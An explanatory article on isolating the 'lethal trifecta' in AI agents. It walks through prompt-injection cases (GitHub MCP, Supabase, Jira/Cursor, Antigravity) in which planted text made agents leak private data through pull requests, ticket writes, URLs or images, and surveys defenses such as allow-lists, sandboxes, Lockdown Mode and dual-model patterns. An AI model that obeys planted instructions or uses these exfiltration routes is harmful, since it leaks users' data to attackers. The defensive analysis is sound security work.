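# Isolating the lethal trifecta in AI agent workflows: model-level controls and their limits

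## The three conditions and where a control can sit

The lethal trifecta is the combination, in one AI agent, of access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and some means of reaching the outside world. An outsider can steal data from an agent that has all three by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a bug report. The agent reads the instructions during ordinary work, fetches the private data and sends it to the outsider. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, named the combination in June 2025, but he and others had described the underlying weakness as early as 2022.

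### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A large language model takes in text and outputs text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so developers give it tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox", each with a short description for the model to read. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model can only express an intent, which the harness carries out. A system that repeats this process until the task is finished is what Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, calls an agent, which "runs tools in a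 loop to achieve a goal".

"Harness" and "scaffolding" do not yet have settled meanings. Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop that runs the calls and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense of "harness" suits a discussion of security because the developer controls all of that software. A tool call is only a request until code executes it, and developers can write that code to reject the call.

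The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for plugging tools into agents. A server is a service that offers data and tools, a host is the application that the user runs, and a client is the connector inside the host. The MCP specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Consent therefore depends on whoever built the host. MCP also makes it easy to combine servers from different makers. An Economist article that Mint republished in September 2025 points out that each server may be secure by itself while the combination has all three conditions of the trifecta.

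### Willison's definition

In the post that named the trifecta, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed these conditions:

- access to the user's private data, which he notes is among the commonest reasons for giving an agent tools at all;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off, which he also calls exfiltration.

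Willison calls the possible routes for external communication "almost limitless". Sending an email counts, and so does fetching a web page, because the page's address can contain the stolen data, which then appears in the logs of the attacker's server. Loading an image can leak data in the same way, as can a link that the agent shows to the user, if the user clicks it.

The conditions apply to the agent as a whole, and a single tool can meet more than one. A mailbox is private, and any stranger can write to it, so an email assistant meets two of the conditions before it sends anything. Willison's post lists seventeen reported attacks on products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A user who assembles an agent from other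 people's tools cannot rely on a vendor for that fix, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Willison's third condition concerns data theft, so it requires a channel that can carry data out. Agents can also do damage outside their own system without sending an attacker any data, for example by paying a refund, deleting a customer's booking or merging bad code. The broader term "external action" covers these as well. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a design rule that draws on Willison's idea, also groups changing a system's state with communicating externally. Willison, commenting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, observed that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when the agent sees no private data. A developer who blocks outbound web requests and claims to have removed the third condition may therefore have stopped a leak but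 left the agent able to pay refunds.

### Why the model follows a stranger's instructions

Attackers can exploit the three conditions to steal data through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content an agent reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a chatbot to say what its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor and overlook the risk to their own users' data.

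Before each step, the harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The model then predicts the tokens that follow. A sentence from a hostile web page reaches the model in the same form as a sentence from the user and goes through the same computation.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the analogy with SQL breaks down here in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. With a parameterised database query, the programmer supplies the command and the user's input separately, so the engine can never interpret the input as a command. He argues that language models have no such boundary to enforce, because there is "only ever ‘next token’". He concludes that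 there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, though he presents this as a judgement about present models, not a proof.

Developers do label the parts of the sequence to distinguish the user's text from a tool's output. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models represent the speaker internally and found that they identify the speaker by how the text sounds, even when the label disagrees. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data and a way to measure it, though only for models that answer a single prompt, which is a simpler case than an agent's loop. The same injection may also fail 99 times and work on the hundredth, according to the article in Mint, so a developer learns little from seeing an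 attack fail a few times.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and limit what a confused model can do. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may, in his view, be a poor use for a language model.

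### The GitHub case of May 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository and read its pull requests, which are proposed code changes. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent do all this on a user's behalf. On 26 May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs published a demonstration attack against it.

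Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository and several private ones who connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's MCP server. The researchers filed an issue with hidden instructions on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted issue, went into the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request contained the names of private projects and the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

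The attack met each condition through a different part of the workflow. Untrusted content came in through the issue tracker. The agent could see whatever private data the user could see, because the server works on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reported. The agent could then send that data out in a pull request, which anyone could read. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* called this combination "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection" on the same day, three weeks before the post that made the name known. The researchers used their own accounts, so the demonstration shows that the attack works but not how often anyone uses it.

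Every tool on the server worked as described, and heise online confirms that the demonstration did not use a bug in GitHub's code. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem with server-side patches, and that users needed protection at the level of the whole agent system. Because the firm sells such protection, its claim is worth checking against what GitHub did next.

GitHub has since described measures that together address all three conditions. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan tool calls in public repositories and by default block any that contained an exposed secret, such as a credential. This would probably not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary and a travel plan are not credentials. In December, GitHub (2025) described an optional Lockdown mode for public repositories, which limits untrusted content by showing the agent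 only content from people with permission to change the code. A read-only setting, which GitHub suggests for sensitive environments, lets the agent read issues and code but not push changes, so it closes the channel that the demonstration used. GitHub (2026) also explains that its interface enforces the permissions of a fine-grained access token, whatever the agent requests. A token without rights to the private repositories would have kept the agent from reading the private data.

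So Invariant Labs was right about the default set-up but too pessimistic about what a server can offer. GitHub can build the settings, but it cannot know which of them a given user can tolerate. A user who adds a web browser or an email tool to the same agent also opens a channel that GitHub's read-only setting does not affect.

### Four places for a control

Developers can put a control in the model itself, in a second model, in code, or with a person. The GitHub demonstration is relevant to all four.

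A control can sit in the model itself, through its training or instructions in its prompt. The model then has to recognize that a passage in an issue or email is not a request from its user, and avoid following it. Invariant Labs reports that fairly simple injections worked on Claude 4 Opus despite its extensive safety training.

A second model can monitor the first. It may screen incoming text for injections, or it may act as an action classifier, which approves or blocks each tool call before it runs. Invariant Labs says, without giving figures, that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed its attack. A second model has a narrower job and sometimes sees less information, which is an advantage. But it is still a language model judging text, and an attacker can write text designed to fool it.

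Code can enforce a rule regardless of what any model concludes. It can run in the harness, in the service behind a tool, or in the network, where an egress control decides which outside addresses the system may contact. For example, Invariant Labs proposed a rule for GitHub that limits an agent to one repository per session. If that rule had been in force, the agent could have read the hostile issue and been deceived by it, but it couldn't have accessed the private repositories. However, code can only enforce rules about things it can check, such as the name of a repository or the address of a recipient, and it can't check whether the user would have wanted the action.

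Finally, a person can approve each step. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which would have given the victim a chance to stop the theft. But Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

David C mainly separates deterministic safeguards, which are code outside the model, from other technical measures. Detecting injections, training models to prioritize genuine instructions and marking which text is data all try, he says, to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He recommends these measures for making attacks harder, but thinks the design should rely mainly on the deterministic safeguards.

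### "Model-level controls" and the support desk

The phrase "model-level controls" obscures that distinction. It comes from *Preventing "Lethal Trifecta" Security Risks in Agentic Systems*, a 2026 forum post on the site of Pega, which sells software for running business processes. The post recommends "model-level controls within structured and governed workflows" to isolate the trifecta's three conditions, and sketches three workflow patterns. A governed workflow is a process whose steps, permissions and approvals are fixed in software, with models used inside single steps. The post does not define a model-level control or name who enforces it. Invariant Labs uses the similar phrase "model-level safeguards" for the model's own training. The Pega post seems to mean something firmer, since it calls it futile to make agents behave consistently through prompting and agent frameworks alone.

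For example, a company might run an AI agent on its support desk to read customers' tickets, look up accounts and send replies. This agent meets all three conditions because anyone can write a ticket, the accounts are private, and the replies leave the company. Pega lists support tickets among the typical jobs that expose a business to the trifecta.

The desk is harder to protect than the GitHub user was. Blocking strangers' content would shut down the service, and so would a read-only mode. An attacker does not need to supply a new destination, because the agent's job is to answer whoever wrote the ticket. Sending out private data is also routine, since customers ask about their own orders, so a theft would mean sending one customer's data to another. An attacker could also go after money instead of data if the company adds a refund tool. The sample support agent that Anthropic describes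 has one; it verifies identity and can pay out up to $100.

Suppose the company adopts a "model-level control". It could train the model to disregard instructions inside tickets, add a warning to the model's prompt, have a second model screen each ticket on arrival, or write code that withholds the account-lookup tool from any model that reads raw tickets. All four restrict what a model receives, what it may output or which requests it will carry out, so all four would satisfy Pega's sentence. Only the last would prevent an attacker who had completely fooled the ticket-reading model from making it look up an account.

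### Who argues for what

In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison wrote in June 2026 that removing one of the three conditions is the only solution, and that the outward channel is usually the easiest to give up. He was welcoming OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests by fixed rules. David C, who prefers deterministic safeguards, is close to this view. Pega prefers to have a fixed workflow decide which step comes next and to use agents inside the steps.

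Researchers at Google proposed another approach in March 2025, a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a small program without seeing any untrusted data, and another reads the untrusted data but can only fill in blanks. This gives security guarantees but limits what the agent can do.

AI companies have mostly relied on better training, according to the article in Mint. Anthropic now makes the boldest claim for controls that don't need a human to approve each step. In August 2026, it reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three of its models running in "auto mode", a setting of its coding agent that blocks some actions without asking the user. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run the test. Willison replied that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

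Meta takes a position between these. Its Rule of Two lets an agent work unsupervised with up to two of the three dangerous properties. An agent that needs all three within one session must be supervised, either through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Much of the disagreement between the other camps is about whether a second model could ever count as reliable in that sense.

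## Removing data access or the outward channel in code

Willison bases his case for removing a condition of the trifecta on what an attacker can influence. Hostile text can mislead the model and any second model that reads it, but it can't change a database permission or a network rule, because the software that enforces these never treats the text as an instruction. When he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode in June 2026, he stressed that its mechanisms were deterministic and didn't depend on evaluation by an AI system, which a devious enough attack could subvert.

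This suggests testing any control by assuming that the model does whatever the attacker wants, then checking what the surrounding software would still let it do. A prompt that tells the agent not to share customer data fails this test, as does a detector that catches 95% of attacks, a rate Willison considers a failing grade in security. A database account without permission to read the customer table passes, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

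Willison also argues that the outward channel is usually the easiest condition to give up. Private data is often the reason for having an agent, and untrusted content is hard to keep out. In August 2025, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a customer's email to a support address could become a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, and reach a developer's coding agent, Cursor, which then leaked a credential. The company behind Cursor replied that it advises users to connect only servers with trusted content. Willison thought this would be difficult because attackers have many ways to get text in front of a model. But an agent that summarizes documents or answers questions needs very few ways to send data out.

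The case for removing the outward channel is weaker when an agent's job is to send messages. The support desk agent has to reply to strangers, so its owner may find it easier to limit the data it can access.

### Limiting what the agent can read

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Users often break this principle by giving agents access to their own accounts, as the victim in the GitHub demonstration did.

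A second demonstration, in July 2025, involved Supabase, which provides databases for software developers and publishes an MCP server that lets agents query them. Researchers at General Analysis described a developer who uses Cursor with this server to look through support tickets, one of which contains hidden instructions from an outsider. The agent reads the ticket, fetches credentials from a private table and writes them into the ticket, where the outsider can read them. Willison (2025) observed that one server had supplied all three conditions, as GitHub's had. The outward channel was a write to the developer's own database, so an egress control on outside websites would not have stopped the leak.

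Supabase runs on Postgres, a database engine that offers row-level security. A developer attaches rules to a table that determine which rows each database user may see. These rules can stop an outsider from reading the credentials directly, but they did not restrict the agent, because it connected through a privileged role that the rules do not cover. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the server had a higher privilege in this case. Both can be true, because a database can enforce its rules and still show everything to an exempt account. Supabase added that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

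Supabase had first tried to protect the model. It wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, checked that weaker models would resist the attack, and experimented with a second model to spot dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk but "did not eliminate it". Its report is useful support for Willison's view because the company would have preferred the opposite result.

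Supabase also offers restrictions in code. Read-only mode runs every query as a database user that cannot write, and Supabase lists eleven other tools that it disables, including those that deploy code and delete branches. The agent can still read private data, but it can no longer write into the ticket, which was the outward channel the attack used. Both Willison and Supabase still consider a read-only connection risky. The agent can read the credentials and send them out through a browser or email tool if the user has given it one. For this partial protection, the developer gives up the agent's ability to correct a record or change the structure of a table.

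Project scoping limits the data by confining the server to one project, whereas an unscoped server can reach every project in the organization. It also removes the agent's tools for listing and creating projects. A third setting switches off whole groups of tools. Supabase recommends the first two by default. A server address copied from its dashboard already includes them, but a user who enters the bare address gets neither.

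Supabase's firmest advice is to keep agents away from production data (the live records of real customers) and connect them to a development copy with invented or obfuscated records. This removes the private data condition and barely hinders someone who is building software. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps alone with AI tools have no such copy and work directly on the live database. The advice is useless for the support desk, since customers ask about real orders.

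Row-level limits suit the support desk better. The company could run each account lookup with the permissions of the customer who wrote the ticket, so that the database returns only that customer's rows. Even an attacker who completely fooled the agent could then retrieve only his own order history. The harness must take the customer's identity from a login, because an attacker could manipulate the model into supplying another customer's number. Supabase has a separate MCP server for an app's own users, which it planned around the app's existing permissions and row-level rules. The agent would lose some useful context under this limit. For example, it could not see that ten other customers had reported the same fault that morning.

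Another option is to divide access by role. Tansive, an early-stage tool for controlling what agents may do, demonstrates this on the Supabase problem. An agent in the engineer role may read the credentials, but Tansive rejects any query on tables that contain text from users, so the agent never reads an outsider's ticket through the database. A developer who needs both the tickets and the credentials must switch between two sessions and avoid copying text from one into the other.

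A developer can also issue a credential narrower than a role, with only the permissions for a single task, and let it expire afterwards. GitHub's fine-grained tokens already let a user exclude private repositories. Not every service supports such narrow credentials. For apps connected manually, Supabase tells users to grant write access to every available scope, and says that narrower scopes will come later. Someone also has to predict which permissions the task will need, and the agent gets stuck if one is missing.

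Coding agents often work in a folder that also holds passwords and access keys, so these secrets need particular care. In November 2025, researchers at PromptArmor showed the danger with Google's coding tool Antigravity. By default, the tool refused to open files excluded by the project's version-control settings, and developers commonly keep keys in such files. After reading a hostile web page, the model reached one of these files through the command line, because the restriction in code covered only one of the routes to the file.

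A key that is never on the machine can't be stolen from it. If the agent needs credentials, Willison recommends using ones from test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. An agent with access only to test accounts can't investigate a fault that occurs only in the live system.

### Closing the outward channel

A remote image can leak data through its address as soon as a chat window displays it. GitLab, which hosts software projects, closed this channel in its assistant Duo in 2025 by adding code that allows links and images only from trusted domains. Salesforce made a similar change to Agentforce that year. Users of these assistants lose images and links from other domains, which hardly matters in a summary of code but would make a shopping assistant much less useful.

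Other software may open the outward channel after the agent has finished. Slack and Discord fetch a preview of any link that someone posts, so an agent with no web access can leak data by posting a link. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do about it*, passes on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice that an app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a related weakness in May 2026. It could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened such an email, the images in it could carry data out. A developer who wants to remove the outward channel therefore has to examine the software that displays the agent's output as well as the agent's tools.

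The usual egress control for web access is a domain allow-list, which names the sites the agent may contact. Anthropic offers one for Claude's web fetch tool, which retrieves pages and PDF files. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* notes that an entry automatically covers a site's subdomains, and warns about look-alike domain names that use letters from other alphabets. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar list and a setting that restricts which types of web request the agent may make.

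An allow-list removes the outward channel only if an attacker cannot receive data through any site on it. This is hard to guarantee, and researchers have found ways through several vendors' lists. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons why OpenAI did not rely on a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted address can end at an attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than any list contains, and if they see frequent warnings, they learn to click through without reading. Allow-lists work better for agents with narrow jobs. The support desk agent, for example, might need only the company's help pages and the delivery firm's tracking site.

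The list must also apply to every program the agent starts. An agent that can run commands can start a program with its own network connection, which a rule inside the agent's browser tool would not affect. Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine, and control its network from outside. The strictest sandbox has no network connection. A coding agent in such a sandbox can edit and test code, but it cannot look up documentation or install a missing package, so someone has to provide these in advance. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a less strict version for the small applications that ChatGPT creates. Their sandbox can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent. This leaves the decision to the user, who may consent without checking the request.

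Since its launch in September 2025, Anthropic's web fetch tool has also blocked any address that Claude composed itself. It fetches only addresses that already appear in the conversation, such as those the user typed or a web search returned. Anthropic introduced this rule to reduce exfiltration.

The rule prevents an attacker from stealing private data by having the model write it into a new address, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions fully. The attacker can plant an address but does not know the data to put in it, and the model, which has the data, cannot add it to an address. Most people would hardly notice the restriction, since they want pages that they or a search engine have found. However, the agent can no longer work out the address of the next page of results or search a site by writing the query into the address.

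Willison had first hoped that the tool would accept only addresses from the user's own prompts. But developers often paste outside text into what the software treats as a user message, and the tool also accepted addresses from the results of other tools. An attacker could still choose some of the pages that Claude visited. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched, after a researcher used such links to extract personal details. Anthropic has also added an option to refuse addresses that appear only in the results of a developer's own tools. In its documentation, Anthropic still warned of residual risk in June 2026, and suggested an allow-list or no web fetching at all for anyone worried about exfiltration.

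OpenAI uses a different test for ChatGPT. It runs a crawler that records addresses on the public web and has no access to users' conversations. Before the agent loads an address automatically, code checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, OpenAI reasons, the address existed independently of the conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's data. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and waits for a decision. Legitimate pages that are very new or personal to one user will presumably fail this check too, so users will see extra warnings.

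### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies several of these restrictions together. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026, at first only for organizations with plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and on 4 June began extending it to personal accounts and small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI switched off features entirely where it could not give strong deterministic guarantees, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

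According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page for the setting, it has these effects:

- ChatGPT browses only cached pages, so results may be out of date or missing.
- Ordinary responses may not display images, and ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode are both off.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network.
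- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though it can still work on files that the user uploads.

Cached browsing, for example, removes the outward channel but keeps some of the usefulness of browsing. ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI already holds, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network for an attacker's server to record. The user can still read about most subjects but can't check current prices or follow breaking news.

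Lockdown Mode leaves the other two conditions in place. ChatGPT keeps its memory of earlier conversations and accepts uploaded files. A hostile instruction in a file or a cached page can still reach the model and distort its answer. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT has to restrict the coding agent separately.

Connected apps leave the largest gap in Lockdown Mode. On personal and small-business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services, and actions that write data to them, when either conflicts with its protections. In workspaces with an administrator, it does not automatically disable every app. The administrator decides which apps and actions remain, so the outward channel can stay open even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling apps they do not trust, and against write actions whose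 results an attacker might see. It rates reading from a trusted app as a lower risk for leaks, but notes that the app can still supply data for an attacker to steal.

Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat. OpenAI does not promise that the setting prevents all data theft, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

In February, OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most people did not need it. The help page now recommends it more broadly to people and organizations that handle sensitive data, but still says it is not for everyone. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that losing features was worthwhile for people at elevated risk. Willison concluded that if some users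 need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect anyone against a determined data thief. OpenAI does not say this, but it labels some network features "Elevated Risk" because the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the dangers.

### Checking the combination before an agent starts

A developer can restrict every tool sensibly and still assemble an agent that meets all three conditions. Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, checks for this before it launches one. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* describes a registry in which each tool has tags for the conditions it brings: private data, untrusted input and external communication. The program combines the tags of all the tools that an agent would receive. In set notation, if *c*(*t*) is the set of tags on tool *t*, an agent with tools *t*₁ to *t*ₙ has the set

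*C* = *c*(*t*₁) ∪ *c*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *c*(*t*ₙ)

If *C* contains all three tags, Bernstein refuses to start the agent and logs the refusal. A tool with no registry entry counts as having all three, so forgetting to tag a tool leads to a refusal. Because the check runs before the agent reads anything, an injection cannot influence it. But an operator can set the check to warn instead of refuse, or to allow everything.

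The support desk agent would have one tool that reads tickets (untrusted content), one that looks up accounts (private data) and one that sends replies (external communication). The check would reject this agent, and the company would have to choose which tool to remove.

| Version of the support agent | Conditions present | Result | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads tickets, looks up accounts, sends replies | All three | Refused | |
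| Reads tickets, looks up accounts, saves a draft | Private data, untrusted content | Starts | An employee must send every reply |
| Reads tickets, sends replies | Untrusted content, external communication | Starts | Answers about a customer's own orders |
| Looks up accounts, sends a notice when an order ships | Private data, external communication | Starts | Answers to anything that customers write |

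The company will probably find the draft version the most useful of the three that start. Its safety still depends on how the employee's screen displays a draft, because a remote image in the draft could leak account data before the employee reads it.

Dropping other tools does not help if a single tool meets all three conditions, because an agent with only that tool would still fail the check. One example is a mailbox tool that can also send messages. Another is the database tool in the Supabase case, which could read tickets, read credentials and write to tickets through the same query function. The developer has to split such a tool or limit what it can do, for instance by connecting it as a read-only database user, and then correct its tags.

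In Bernstein's own registry, 16 of the 19 entries for coding agents have all three tags by default, because such an agent can usually read a project's files, fetch web pages and publish code. If an operator left these entries unchanged, the check would refuse nearly every popular coding agent. Bernstein's guidance is to narrow an agent's tools or credentials first, so much of the burden of the check is the time operators spend redesigning their agents.

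The tags also do not distinguish a comment on a public page from one on a private page, so the check may refuse a harmless combination. They can't cover network connections that an agent makes outside its listed tools, and Bernstein recommends a sandbox and network isolation for those. People write the tags by hand, and a project's own tags override the ones that come with the program, so a missing tag could let a dangerous combination through.

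Bernstein's third tag follows Willison's narrower definition and covers only sending data. The file-deletion tool has no tags, so an agent that reads hostile text and can delete files may pass the check. The support company would have the same gap if it gave the draft-writing agent a refund tool and considered only whether the tool sends data to an attacker when tagging it. If it tagged refunds as an external action, the check would prevent the agent from starting.

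## Letting a fixed workflow choose the next step

Bernstein's check rejects a support agent that reads tickets, looks up accounts and sends replies. The company can still automate all three jobs by dividing them among separate steps and using ordinary code to select the next step. A model still reads strangers' text and may be fooled by it, but the text can't determine what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

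### Pega's two automated patterns

Pega mainly recommends a pattern it calls "Deterministic, with Agents". A workflow defines the route that most cases take from arrival to closure, with alternative routes for exceptions. Software moves each case along these routes, and each model has a scope suited to its step. On the support desk, for example, a model might sort the ticket into a category, then code would fetch the order and check whether it qualifies for a refund.

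In the other automated pattern, "Governed Agentic Orchestration", an agent supervises the case. When untrusted content arrives, the agent must first call a tool or workflow from a predefined set. An attacker who fools the agent can make it start the wrong procedure, but only one from that set. Pega concedes that agents in this pattern need tighter limits, because an orchestrating agent could start a series of steps that together complete the trifecta. In a further pattern, a person approves every outgoing message.

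Pega, which sells workflow software, gives no test results for any of these patterns. In its post, Pega calls them non-lethal only "if implemented securely", and it says that a workflow can parse untrusted content safely but doesn't explain how. This omission is serious because a hostile instruction could travel through the workflow's approved steps. For example, if one model summarizes the ticket and the next step gives the summary to a model that can look up accounts, an instruction in the ticket could reach the second model through the summary.

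### Willison's two models

Willison (2023) proposed a way to prevent this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before he named the trifecta. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools, and the developer should expect it to "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models and carries out the actions.

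The controller keeps outside text away from the privileged model by storing it under a variable name. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as variable 1. The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as variable 2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display variable 2, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary.

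Willison makes one exception, which is that the quarantined model may return an answer to the privileged model if code can verify it, for instance by checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. Free text doesn't qualify, because a cleverly written email could make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output. He gives the same warning about any system that feeds one model's output into another.

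Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model defeats the design. The user can also undo the protection by pasting a stranger's text into a request. Even if the software works perfectly, the quarantined model might write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

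The quarantined model can also put a false value in a variable. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to an address mentioned in an email, a hostile email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would use it without seeing it. Willison later welcomed Google's CaMeL, which checks where each piece of data may go, partly because it addressed a flaw in his pattern.

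### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They advise developers to build agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns for doing this, including one from Willison. Willison (2025) called the paper an excellent addition to the literature.

| Pattern | What the model sees | What it may output | What the pattern isolates |
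|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The user's request, but no results of actions | A choice from a fixed list of actions | Untrusted content in results, which no model reads |
| Plan-then-execute | The request while planning, and tool results later | A plan, then the details of the planned calls | External action, because outside text cannot add a call |
| Map-reduce | One outside document for each isolated model | A value in a fixed format, such as yes or no | Untrusted content, which the model with tools never reads |
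| Dual LLM | Privileged model: the request and variable names. Quarantined model: outside text | Privileged model: tool calls. Quarantined model: stored text or a checked value | Untrusted content, which the model with tools never reads |
| Code-then-execute | The request, before any outside data | A program that calls tools and models without tools | External action, because the program fixes the calls |
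| Context-minimization | The request at first, and later only the results | A database query, then a reply | Untrusted content in the request, which code removes before the reply |

The action-selector pattern gives the strongest protection but the least flexibility. A customer service bot might have three actions, which link customers to their last order, password settings or payment settings. The model only matches the customer's request to one of these actions. But an assistant that tidies a user's files would lose most of its value, because developers would have to write every command in advance and the model could no longer judge which files are about tax.

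With plan-then-execute, the agent reads the results of its actions. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Fixing the names of the tools may not be enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a file assistant limited to searching and moving files could still find sensitive documents and put them on a public network drive. Code-then-execute, which CaMeL implements, replaces the plan with a full program, but a hostile calendar entry could still change the email's text.

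Developers who withdraw a tool partway through a plan also have to choose the right moment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that injected instructions cause no extra leaks if the system withdraws every tool they could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores any of them. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection makes a single call. Withdrawing the sending tool after the agent reads an email but before it fetches a secret can be too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and an injection in the email could send that data before the tool is withdrawn.

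The map-reduce pattern suits jobs with many documents. To collect a month's invoices, an agent could give each file to a separate model whose only output is whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file into the collection by making the model misclassify it, but could also do so by making the file look like an invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

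Context-minimization defends against attacks by the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a price and add instructions to grant a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and code then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the query results alone. The reply can't address anything else the customer said.

### A ticket with 24 possible outcomes

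Suppose the support company gives each new ticket to a quarantined model with no tools and no account data. The model must return one of eight categories, such as "late delivery" or "refund request", and one of three urgency levels. Code checks that both values are on the company's lists and passes the ticket to an employee if either is not. Otherwise, the code starts the procedure for that category. For a late delivery, it looks up the logged-in customer's orders, and a second model writes a reply from the order record without seeing the ticket.

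The second model has private data and a way to send it out, but no untrusted content, so it no longer meets all three conditions. This holds only if the order record contains no text that customers can write, such as a note to the delivery driver. The developer would have to remove any such text before passing the record to the model.

A hostile ticket may completely control the quarantined model, but can select only one of these outcomes:

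8 × 3 = 24, and log₂ 24 = log₂ 8 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3 + 1.6 = 4.6 bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A 100-character summary that uses only the 26 letters and the space could take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, which is about 475 bits. Most of those summaries would be gibberish, but many would be short instructions in plain English. By contrast, none of the 24 outcomes contains an instruction that the company didn't write.

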